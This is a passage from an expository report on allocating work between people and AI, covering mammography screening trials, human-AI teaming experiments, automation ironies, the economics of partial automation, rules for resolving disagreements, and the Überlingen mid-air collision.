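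This focuses the second reader's time on the mammograms where it is most likely to matter. In earlier studies of stored mammograms, the highest-scoring tenth contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening had detected, so a second reading of the rest would seldom change the outcome.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

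| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The main test of safety was the rate of interval cancers, because screening can find more slow-growing tumours and still miss the dangerous ones. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just within the 20% limit, so the result meets the standard,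 but it does not show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

Routing alone can hardly explain the extra cancers detected. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing the second reader from most mammograms should have lowered detection slightly. Routing saved time, but the extra detections more likely came from the scores and marks that the radiologists saw, perhaps together with the instruction to recall the top 1%. The trial introduced the routing and the AI's advice at the same time, so it cannot measure their effects separately.

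All the readings took place at one unit, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of breast imaging. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not set out to measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis is a concern because the AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. About half of the increase was in high-grade cases, which doctors have more reason to treat.

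A radiologist also looked at every mammogram, so a person could still find a cancer that the AI had given a low score. In the control-room example, nobody checks an alarm that the AI wrongly handles on its own. MASAI is therefore good evidence for using AI to decide which cases get a second opinion, but much weaker evidence for taking people off the low-risk cases altogether.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept two readings of each mammogram but replaced one of the radiologists with AI. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a radiologist and AI together detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did, or slightly more (a ratio of 1.04, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09). The review advises against averaging this result with MASAI's because the trials tested different things. A clinic choosing between the two designs would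 have to decide whether the AI should read mammograms as one of the two readers or only determine how many radiologists read each one.

### Models that choose when to involve a person

The MASAI researchers set the threshold for a second reader in advance. But a language model working through a longer task may have to choose at every step whether to act or involve someone. *Who Takes the Lead?*, the October 2026 experiment with four models, was designed to distinguish good choices of this kind from bad ones.

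A model and a person each controlled a marker in a five-by-five maze and tried to get either marker to a target in as few turns as possible. Only one marker could move per turn. The model could move its own marker or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction, and the person was free to ignore any suggestion. The researchers varied only the starting positions, so that the model's route was two steps shorter than the person's, equally long, or two steps longer. The model wasn't told which case it was in, but it had the full map and could work this out.

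Each model first solved 50 mazes alone. GPT 5.6 Sol and Command A+ finished all of them within ten turns and Qwen 3.8 27B finished 98%, but an older model, Command R, finished only 22%. In the 480 games with a person, the three strong models mostly made the first move themselves unless the person's route was shorter. Command R showed no sensible pattern, involving the person in 30% of first moves when its own route was shorter, 55% when the routes were equal, and 42.5% when the person's was shorter.

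Averaged over the three conditions, Command R gave the person 42.5% of first moves and GPT 5.6 Sol gave 27.5%. Command R assigned turns without regard to who was closer, so judging the models by how often they involved people would wrongly make it look like the better collaborator. An employer who sets a target for how many cases an AI must refer to staff could make the same mistake.

Every wrong first move by GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen was to move alone when the person was closer. In the control room, the equivalent error is the AI keeping a case it should pass on, which is the harder kind of error to notice.

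The experiment is small and rather artificial. Four of its authors played all the human parts, in one kind of maze. The person's only advantage was a shorter route, which the model could calculate. At work, a person's advantage more often comes from knowing something the model doesn't, so the model would have to recognise a gap in its own information. The maze reversed this, since the person could see only the squares nearby. That may be why no model ever gave up a first move without suggesting a direction.

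### Dividing each case into stages

When people and AI divide a task into stages, they have to settle who does which, and people may want to change this as the work goes on. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied this with a form of chess in which one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Each of 21 club players chose a role on every turn, and an AI that imitates intermediate human players took the other. The players made more than 1,100 of these choices in total.

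Players generally kept the same role, and when they switched, their next moves tended to be worse. Switching may have disrupted their thinking, or they may have switched because the position was already difficult; the correlation doesn't show which. In interviews, many players said they felt that naming the piece gave them more control, even though their partner then chose the move. Players also chose roles based on how good they thought the AI was and which subtask seemed harder.

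The order of the stages also matters. Usually the AI produces a range of options, and people then select and refine them. In the simulation in *When Should AI Follow?*, the opposite order worked better when the person was a high performer, because the simulated AI gives equal weight to all the earlier decisions in its memory. It therefore follows a bad start as closely as a good one. After a bad start, an AI that ignored the earlier decisions and tried things at random did better. When the AI went first, the benefit shrank as the person had to build on more of its decisions.

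This paper is a working draft, and its "human" and "AI" differ mainly in how they weigh past decisions, so the results would apply to any two workers who differed in that way. A separate experiment on company takeovers had a similar result. An expert chose the variables for predicting how share prices would react, and a machine then refined the formula. This worked better than letting the machine search first, which produced formulas that fitted past deals but failed on new ones. Neither result gives much reason to expect the best outcome when an AI drafts and a junior employee revises, as happens in many offices now.

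### What partners need from each other

When people and machines depend on each other's work, each needs to be able to see what the other is doing and how it is getting on, anticipate what it will do next, and change what it does. Researchers call these observability, predictability and directability. In the control room, the operators need to see which alarms the AI has kept, know in advance what sorts it will keep, and be able to take one back.

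The MASAI procedure did fairly well on all three. Radiologists saw the score for every examination, the threshold for a second reader was fixed, and they could clear a woman even if the AI had given her a high score. The chess players had less information, because they had to infer their AI partner's strength from its moves. Improving an AI can also make it less predictable. If a supplier updates the AI to handle more kinds of alarm, its accuracy may rise while the operators' knowledge of what it will do goes out of date.

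Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, turn similar requirements into a framework for designing human-AI teams. The framework centres on three functions that any group has to perform: reasoning, memory and attention. For example, the AI might scan constantly for problems and retrieve past decisions, while people interpret unclear cases and decide between conflicting aims. Further rules have to connect these functions by assigning roles and decision rights. In lending, AI would score the applications and loan officers would decide the borderline ones. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues recommend setting confidence thresholds below which the AI must refer a case, requiring both parties to agree before critical actions, and reviewing mistakes afterwards to adjust the thresholds. They also want people to keep final authority at critical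 points.

Gonzalez and colleagues' advice on where to form such teams is less well supported. They expect the largest gains in uncertain tasks where people and AI make different errors, such as classification and diagnosis. They cite the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, but that review found average losses in decisions of this kind. The two can be partly reconciled, because a person decided every case in nearly all of those experiments, and with routing a person does not. Gonzalez and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes, and may not carry over to long-term or high-stakes work.

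### Tool or teammate

Researchers disagree about whether to call such a system a teammate. Boy (2022), in *Is the machine a partner or a tool?*, called this a major issue for human-AI teams. The paper associated fixed automation with expected situations, and more autonomous, coordinated agents with unexpected ones. On that view, a system that sorts alarms by a fixed rule is a tool, while one that must work with operators to decide how to handle an unfamiliar fault is closer to a partner.

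Gonzalez and colleagues defend the word "teammate", saying that it describes a process of working together and does not imply that the AI is like a person. In their view, it also draws attention to questions that do not arise with a tool, such as who has authority over what and who is responsible. *When Should AI Follow?* similarly argues for treating AI as an agent, because people who think of it as a tool ask only whether it assists or replaces someone and overlook how the stages of the joint work should fit together.

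But users do not read the definition, and to most people a teammate is someone who shares the aim, notices when a colleague is struggling, speaks up when unsure and takes some of the blame. An AI may do none of these things reliably. Gonzalez and colleagues themselves list overconfident failures among AI's weaknesses and state that it cannot bear responsibility. A new operator who hears that the AI is "part of the team" could reasonably assume that it will mention an alarm it isn't sure about. That assumption is wrong when the AI mistakes an unusual alarm for a routine one.

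Neither side's argument shows what users infer from the word "teammate". A simple experiment could give two groups the same system, call it a tool for one and a teammate for the other, and compare how many of its mistakes each group catches. Until there is good evidence like this, the word seems useful among designers, who have to think about handovers and authority anyway, but risky on the screen or in training material. It would be safer to tell users which cases the AI handles itself, how often it gets them wrong, and how to take one back.

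## The replacement model: AI performs the whole function

Under the replacement model, people only watch, handle exceptions or take over after a failure, whereas in a partnership they still perform part of the function.

### Reasons to hand over a whole function

For any division of work, Dickerson and colleagues ask whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. It is seldom both, so people usually keep some of the work.

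The clearest reason to hand a whole function to AI is that people are too slow to perform it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review from the bodies that advise the US government on science, gives the example of cybersecurity, where an automated attack can do its damage before anyone reads the warning. Some US Air Force fighters have a system that takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system has reportedly saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

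When work is dangerous, an operator can often steer a machine from a safe distance. Danger therefore justifies handing the decisions to AI only where the connection is too slow or unreliable for remote control.

Organisations may also hand over a function because the machine is reliably better. In the study by Cabitza and colleagues, AI alone was more accurate than unaided readers in three of the four areas of medicine tested. A higher average isn't enough, though, if the machine's rare mistakes are much worse than a person's. Finally, the AI may be cheaper. It can be the better choice even if it is slightly less accurate, provided that the savings exceed the cost of the extra mistakes.

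The reason for replacing people with AI also affects whether they can take over when it fails. If people were too slow to perform the function, the backup has to be another machine. If the employer only wanted to save money, people could still take over, but fewer would be available because the savings come from employing fewer of them.

### A ruptured tube in a nuclear plant

Dickerson and colleagues describe a steam-generator accident that involves automatic, human and passive functions. In this type of plant, hot water from the reactor flows through tubes in a steam generator and boils a separate supply of water outside them. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the steam system. The reactor has to shut down at once, which engineers call a trip.

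| Function | What performs it | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the nuclear reaction | An automatic protection system, using sensor data | Trip the reactor by hand if the automatic trip fails |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator | Operators, following a procedure | All the steps, though automation could take them over |
| Keep the core cool | Natural circulation of water | Monitor the cooling; maintain the equipment beforehand |

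Only the trip fits the replacement model. The protection system acts without anyone's approval, and the operator backs it up. The trip suits full automation because it is one well-defined action, and an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. A conventional system also acts on fixed limits that engineers can list and test. An AI that had learned from past data when to trip a reactor would be much harder to check.

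To isolate the generator, operators stop the main feedwater to it, close its main steam isolation valve, close the drains and blowdown valves, and redirect auxiliary feedwater to the other generators, all in quick succession. The procedure dictates these steps, so they require little human judgement. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take them over during the accident while the operator concentrates on harder decisions.

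Human error can still affect a function after the operator is removed from it. The natural circulation that cools the core depends on equipment that people design and maintain, which makes it a passive safety feature by Dickerson and colleagues' own definitions, though they call it an inherent safety characteristic. A worker who leaves a bypass valve closed after maintenance could weaken the cooling long before a tube ruptures.

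### The work left to people

After a handover, people still have to monitor the AI, handle exceptions, recover from failures and answer for the result. Exceptions are the easiest of these to organise because the AI alerts someone when there is something to do. Monitoring is harder because a person has to notice problems that the system doesn't report. Recovery is harder still because the operator must first find out what the AI has already done, such as which valves it closed during the night in the hypothetical control room. The company is answerable to its regulator for those valves whether a person or the AI closed them.

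In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes the work left to people harder. Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify in advance and leave people the rest. Those remaining tasks are harder than average and tend to arise when something has already gone wrong. People are also less prepared for them, because the machine now does the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

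Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", as the National Academies summarise them, are that more advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial but makes people less likely to have the manual skills they need. When people do take over, they are also likely to face a high workload and need advanced cognitive skills. Suppose an operator who used to handle 300 faults a year now handles only the three hardest. The operator then gets 1% as much practice as before.

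People also have to do the monitoring, a job that Fitts and colleagues already thought suited people badly. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), from an issue of the journal *Ergonomics* marking 40 years of Bainbridge's paper, notes the irony that dividing work by strengths, as the Fitts list does, can leave people with the monitoring.

Employers can restore some of the practice that people lose to automation. Dickerson and colleagues report that US airport baggage screeners receive training trials mixed in with real bags, so that they stay able to detect very rare targets. Control-room operators at the US Missile Defense Agency train on a system identical to the real one, because they may never operate the real controls. Employers can also have people perform the automated function by hand from time to time. These methods reduce the savings from automation, and a simulator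 can only rehearse failures that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge's argument is weakest where people do not have to take over, as with a passive cooling system that works, but few employers who put an AI in charge of a function can assume that people will not have to take over.

### The lumberjack effect

People are out of the loop when they no longer know enough about a process to step in effectively. They lack situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies name three causes of being out of the loop: problems with monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor information from the machine; and lower engagement when the machine does more.

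Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined data from 18 experiments on the effects of the degree of automation. They define the degree as higher when a machine takes on later stages of a function, such as deciding and acting, or does more within a stage. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked. It also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the machine failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

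*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flying experiment that compared partial with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot kept control of weapon release. With this division, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. This is consistent with their being more engaged, but slower responses under full automation do not show that pilots would fail to recover from a problem.

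More automation can still be the better choice despite the lumberjack effect, because routine operation is much more common than failure. Suppose full automation saves a plant $200 per shift compared with partial automation, but a failure costs $50,000 instead of $20,000 because the operators take longer to understand it. The extra $30,000 cancels the savings from 150 shifts, so full automation saves money overall if failures happen less than once every 150 shifts. Making the AI more reliable makes failures rarer, but it may also raise the cost of each one. The National Academies use the term "automation conundrum" for the problem that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must take over.

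Most of the literature that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed recommends a moderate level of automation, which they identify with levels five and six on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But at level six the machine acts on its own choice unless the operator intervenes in time, so "moderate" automation can include the replacement model with a person monitoring. The National Academies are less hopeful about intermediate levels, concluding that they reduce the loss of situation awareness seen under full automation, but generally not by enough to overcome it. Explanations from the AI do not help until the person is looking at the AI. The National Academies expect AI that gathers and combines information to cause the least trouble, and AI that completes an entire function to cause the most.

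Other researchers doubt that such findings can guide design. David Kaber pointed to inconsistent trends across individual experiments on levels of automation. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning expressed reservations about using experimental data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study complex systems directly and draw design principles from the results. Wickens, a co-author of the 2014 meta-analysis, defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), replying that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

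The critics have a point that real control rooms are more complex than laboratory studies, which usually put one person in front of one machine. A control room has several people who can notice each other's mistakes, and it has faults that no experimenter planned. Later statements of the effect do not settle the matter, since some only repeat it, as Johnson (2025) does by citing the 2014 meta-analysis. Research on cars offers some separate support. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers' situation awareness deteriorated, compared with manual driving, when they turned to other tasks. Drivers can do this more easily in highly automated cars than with adaptive cruise control, which still requires attention to the road. The harm therefore seems to depend heavily on what people do with the attention that automation frees. The evidence is good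 enough to justify requiring a test of what happens when a system fails, but it cannot be used to predict how much worse the operators at a particular plant will do.

### A better monitor or a better AI

Suppose the AI in the control room handles 10,000 alarms a month and responds wrongly to 0.5% of them, or 50. An operator monitors its responses and catches 40% of the errors. That is 20 errors caught and 30 let through. In general,

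errors let through = number of alarms × AI's error rate × (1 − monitor's catch rate).

| Arrangement | AI errors | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Monitor catches 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| AI errs on 0.25% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| AI errs on 0.25%, monitor catches 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| AI errs on 0.25%, no monitor | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Halving the AI's error rate helps more than raising the monitor's catch rate from 40% to 60%. The monitor would have to catch 70% of errors to help as much. Even without a monitor, the better AI lets through fewer errors than the original AI with the 40% monitor.

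A less attentive monitor could cancel out a smaller improvement in the AI. If the AI's error rate falls only to 0.4%, it makes 40 errors a month. If the monitor becomes less attentive and catches only 25% of them, 30 get through, the same number as before. The automation conundrum makes such a decline in attention plausible, but the 25% figure is invented.

Monitoring also takes time and can introduce errors, neither of which the table includes. If the operator spends 30 seconds on each response, checking all 10,000 takes about 83 hours a month, or more than four hours for each error caught. The operator will also sometimes reverse a correct response. Reversing only 0.2% of the 9,950 correct responses each month creates about 20 new errors, which cancels the benefit of monitoring. Monitoring is most useful where a few errors are far more serious than the rest and the operator can concentrate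 on those.

The plant would not see most of these numbers. It would know about the 20 errors the operator caught, but the other 30 might be discovered much later or never. If the number of caught errors fell from 20 to 10, the AI might have improved or the operator might have stopped paying attention. The plant could find out which by inserting known errors, as with the baggage screeners.

### Why partial automation can be cheaper

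Even if a better AI is usually the more effective improvement, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that it is often cheaper to stop improving the AI before it can work without human help. More training data, larger models and longer training all make an AI more accurate, but each addition helps less than the one before, so each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm should stop when the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves.

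In this invented example, a firm pays $1 million in wages for a function and can buy AI of different levels of quality. The last column assumes that ten identical firms share the cost of the AI equally.

| Share of work the AI does | Cost of the AI | Wages still to pay | Total for one firm alone | Total per firm if ten share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
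| 80% | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| 95% | $350,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 | $85,000 |
| 100% | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $60,000 |

The firm should stop at 95% automation if it pays for the AI alone, because automating the last 5% costs $250,000 and saves only $50,000. If ten firms share the AI, that last step costs each of them $25,000, and full automation becomes the cheapest choice.

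To estimate how much labour an AI saves, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty it removes:

share of labour saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the AI leaves) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty that competent workers leave).

A result above 1 counts as 1, which means full automation. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers starts with an uncertainty of 0.69 on Li and colleagues' scale. If competent workers leave 0.10 and the AI leaves 0.20, the AI removes 0.49 of the 0.59 that workers remove, so it saves 83% of the labour. Li and colleagues support this approach with experiments in which people took longer to choose when there was more uncertainty. Applying findings about reaction times to a working day is a large extrapolation.

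They applied the model to 420 tasks in which workers examine something visually, such as screening baggage or identifying animals. A 2023 survey of 3,778 people supplied the error rates that employers tolerate. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves, and five researchers checked its estimates. To find out what accuracy costs, the team trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and difficulty. For a judgement with two possible answers, a small training effort saved 80% of the labour and a medium one saved 91%. The medium effort used four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times larger. With 500 possible answers, the small effort saved 35% and the medium one 75%.

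The results depend heavily on how many employers share a system. These percentages are shares of the pay for visual work that AI could technically do:

| Who uses one AI system | Full automation | Partial automation | Not worth automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. The first row supports this for firms that build their own systems, but the second row is evidence against it. Li and colleagues treat economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, but note that suppliers of language models already sell the same service to many firms. Even when partial automation is the cheapest choice, the AI does 93.4% of the visual work on average if the firms in an industry group share a system.

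In this study, "full automation" covers only the visual part of a task. Well over half of airport security screeners' work falls outside the visual tasks studied, and the model would automate about 24% of their working time. Across the US economy, the total is less than 4% of all pay.

Some of the model's cost estimates are rough. Its engineering cost, about $3.5 million per system over five years, comes from one IBM forecasting project and not from image recognition. Cheaper engineering would make automation worthwhile for many more individual firms. In the model, people also do only the work the AI leaves over, and nobody is paid to monitor the AI's share. The model therefore omits the out-of-the-loop problem, which could make partial or full automation more expensive than it appears.

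### What faster progress changes

The rising cost of accuracy favours partial automation only while the last improvements remain expensive. In the invented example, full automation becomes cheapest for the single firm once the price of AI falls by more than 80%. Rapid progress could make this happen, because a firm that starts with a better general model needs to pay for less additional accuracy.

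*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the cost model, estimates how fast AI is improving at text-based work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 ratings of output from 41 language models on tasks from their own fields. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, success rates will reach 88–97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario, because growth in computing power or improvements in methods could slow.

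The models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. This matters for replacement because whole functions tend to take longer than their subtasks. It also suggests that AI will gradually become able to take over a function, giving employers time to plan what people will do afterwards.

A 97% success rate would still be too low for many functions. The AI in the control-room example is right 99.5% of the time and still makes 50 errors a month. At the measured pace, a failure rate of 3% would take another six or seven years to fall to 0.5%. The measured pace is an average for general models across very different tasks, and a system built for one narrow function may reach 0.5% much sooner.

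Until then, the cost of partial automation depends on whether the AI can identify which of its answers are wrong. If it can, people handle only those, much as Li and colleagues assume. Otherwise, someone has to check every answer to find the 3% that fail, which uses up much of the saving.

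## Rules that decide whose judgement prevails

Precedence is the rule that determines which answer takes effect when a person checks an AI's answer and disagrees with it. An organisation that never chooses a rule still ends up with one, usually because the software has a default action when nobody responds.

| Rule | What happens if nobody responds | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The person always prevails | Nothing, until the person decides | Supplemental |
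| The machine always prevails | The machine's decision takes effect | Replacement |
| The AI acts only after consent | Nothing | Partnership divided by stage |
| The AI acts unless a person vetoes in time | The AI's action goes ahead | Replacement with monitoring |
| The more confident party prevails | The AI's answer stands, as the only one | Partnership |
| A third party decides | The case waits | Supplemental or partnership |
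| Either may stop; both must agree to continue | The work stays stopped | Partnership, or a second check with power to block |

One workplace can use several of these rules. A plant might let the AI close a valve by itself but require an operator's consent to reopen it.

### One side always prevails

A rule that the person always prevails requires that person to have enough information, time and skill to judge the case. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar condition from a NATO research group, which holds that meaningful human control requires people to be able to make informed choices early enough to influence what the system does. A right to overrule the AI is of little use to an operator who sees only its conclusion, or sees it too late to act. The rule also fails when the person has everything they need but is a worse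 judge than the AI, because their overrides then, on average, replace better answers with worse ones.

If the machine always prevails, nobody present can correct it. Its function must therefore be narrow enough to test thoroughly, its sensors must be reliable, and a wrong action must be tolerable. The rule fails when a sensor breaks or something happens that the designers did not foresee. The automatic reactor trip is closer to a rule that lets either side stop the process than to this one, because operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

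### Consent and veto

Under a consent rule, which corresponds to level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the person has to answer before the "last time to decide". This term, from *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), means the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. For example, if an overloaded power line will disconnect itself in ten minutes and rerouting the current takes four, the operator has to decide within six minutes. If the AI needs two of those minutes to find a remedy, the operator has four left to approve it.

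Under a veto rule, which corresponds to level six, the person has to notice the AI's message, understand it and object before the time runs out.

Consent and veto rules fail differently when work arrives too fast. An operator who needs 20 seconds to examine each proposed action can examine three a minute. If five arrive each minute, a consent rule creates a backlog that grows by 120 actions an hour. A veto rule avoids the backlog, but two out of five actions take effect without anyone having examined them. Consent is therefore safer where waiting does little harm, but not where waiting is worse than an occasional wrong action. Managers can see a backlog, so they are more likely to address it, but it also puts pressure on the operator to approve actions without reading them.

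### Confidence, arbiters and the power to stop

Letting the more confident party prevail works only if both sides are right about as often as they claim. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that an alarm is real, and the AI is 70% sure that it is harmless. If real and harmless alarms are equally common, errors are independent and both confidence figures are accurate, the chance of a real hazard is 79%, so the operator should prevail. But if the operator is right only 60% of the time when 90% sure, the alarm is probably harmless (61%), and the rule still picks the operator. The rule therefore favours the overconfident party, and a person who wants to win a dispute can do so by claiming to be certain.

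A third party, such as a shift supervisor, can decide instead. Mussi and colleagues note that power-grid companies designate a lead operator in advance, for example by geographical area or by passing the decision up to management. The arbiter has to be available in time and should judge the case before learning which judgement came from the person and which from the AI, because otherwise they may simply side with a colleague or the machine.

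The last rule lets either side stop the work and requires both to agree before it continues. It works only where stopping is safe, as it is for a conveyor belt but not for an aircraft in flight. The rule fails when the two sides deadlock or stop the work too often, so someone also needs the authority to restart it after a dispute.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose that, for one class of alarm, the operator is right 90% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time. Each gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the hazard is real, and their errors are independent.

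| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Operator wrong | 9.5% | 0.5% |

The operator and the AI disagree in 14% of cases. The AI is right in 9.5% of all cases and the operator in 4.5%, so the AI is right in 68% of the disagreements. Overall accuracy is 90% if the operator always prevails and 95% if the AI always does.

An arbiter who picks the right side in 80% of disputes raises accuracy to 85.5 + 0.8 × 14 = 96.7%. One who is right in less than 68% of disputes does worse than always following the AI, and tossing a coin gives 92.5%. Even a perfect arbiter cannot exceed 99.5%, because the arbiter never sees the cases in which both sides make the same mistake.

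Out of 1,000 alarms, the arbiter who is right 80% of the time decides 140 and makes 17 fewer mistakes than the AI would alone, which is about eight decisions for each mistake prevented. This result assumes the arbiter is also right 80% of the time on disputed alarms, which are probably harder than average. A supervisor who judges 90% of all alarms correctly may do much worse on these.

Arbitration helps less if the operator and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If they are both wrong on the same 3% of alarms instead of 0.5%, while their individual accuracies stay the same, they disagree in only 9% of cases, and the AI is right in 78% of those. The same arbiter then raises accuracy from 95% to just 95.2%, which would hardly justify the supervisor's time.

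### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, every mistake has counted equally. But stopping a pump for a harmless alarm might lose an hour's production, while ignoring a real leak could be far more expensive. Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit and a missed hazard costs 50. If *p* is the probability of a hazard, continuing costs 50*p* on average and stopping costs 1 − *p*. Stopping is cheaper when 50*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51 (about 2%).

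This favours whoever asks to stop. If real and harmless alarms are equally common, the chance of a hazard is 68% when only the AI asks to stop and 32% when only the operator does. The operator is probably wrong in the second case, but 32% is still far above the 2% threshold, so the plant should stop. The party that wants to continue should prevail only if it is almost certain that there is no hazard.

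The next table applies different rules to 1,000 alarms, of which 100 are real hazards. It measures harm in needless stops and counts each missed hazard as 50 of them.

| Rule | Missed hazards | Needless stops | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator prevails | 10 | 90 | 90.0% | 590 |
| AI prevails | 5 | 45 | 95.0% | 295 |
| Arbiter, right in 80% of disputes | 3.3 | 29.7 | 96.7% | 195 |
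| Either may stop | 0.5 | 130.5 | 86.9% | 156 |
| Both must agree to stop | 14.5 | 4.5 | 98.1% | 730 |

A plant that chose a rule by accuracy would pick the one that misses the most hazards and costs the most. The least accurate rule costs the least.

Letting either side stop the pump becomes wasteful when real hazards are very rare. With these accuracies, an objection from the operator alone justifies a stop only if more than about 4% of alarms are real; for the AI alone, the threshold is about 1%. The table also leaves out the effect of needless stops on staff, who may begin to restart a pump without looking after doing so 130 times.

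### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes and for a third aircraft on another screen, while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. Both planes carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close.

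Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). With 43 seconds left, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either advisory and repeated his instruction. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

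The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on US guidance, which put TCAS first. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator (FAA), reports that investigators concluded each crew had followed the procedures it had learned. Either rule would have been safer if both crews had followed it. If both had followed TCAS, they would not have collided. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended, which might also have kept them apart, although the instruction came too late to guarantee the required separation.

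The 1997 training objectives of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, stated that pilots should follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. ICAO (2002) reminded governments of this after the accident. But the BFU found the international rules and the instructions from operators and the TCAS manufacturer incomplete and partly contradictory. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had already nearly collided near Yaizu after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Investigators of that incident also found the international rules unclear, according to the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary.

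ICAO then strengthened its rules, effective November 2003. Under ICAO (2003), pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. ICAO's procedures for controllers also forbid them to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the original clearance.

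ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that a controller may not know about an advisory, and that when both planes have the system, their advisories complement each other. This is a good case for letting the machine prevail over the controller even if TCAS does not have better judgement in general, because it has coordinated the two aircraft and there is no time for discussion. The pilot still flies the plane and can refuse the advisory in an emergency, so some human check remains.

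### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the pilots at Überlingen, who should have followed the machine instead of a person, the pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents were right to resist the machine but could not stop it in time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

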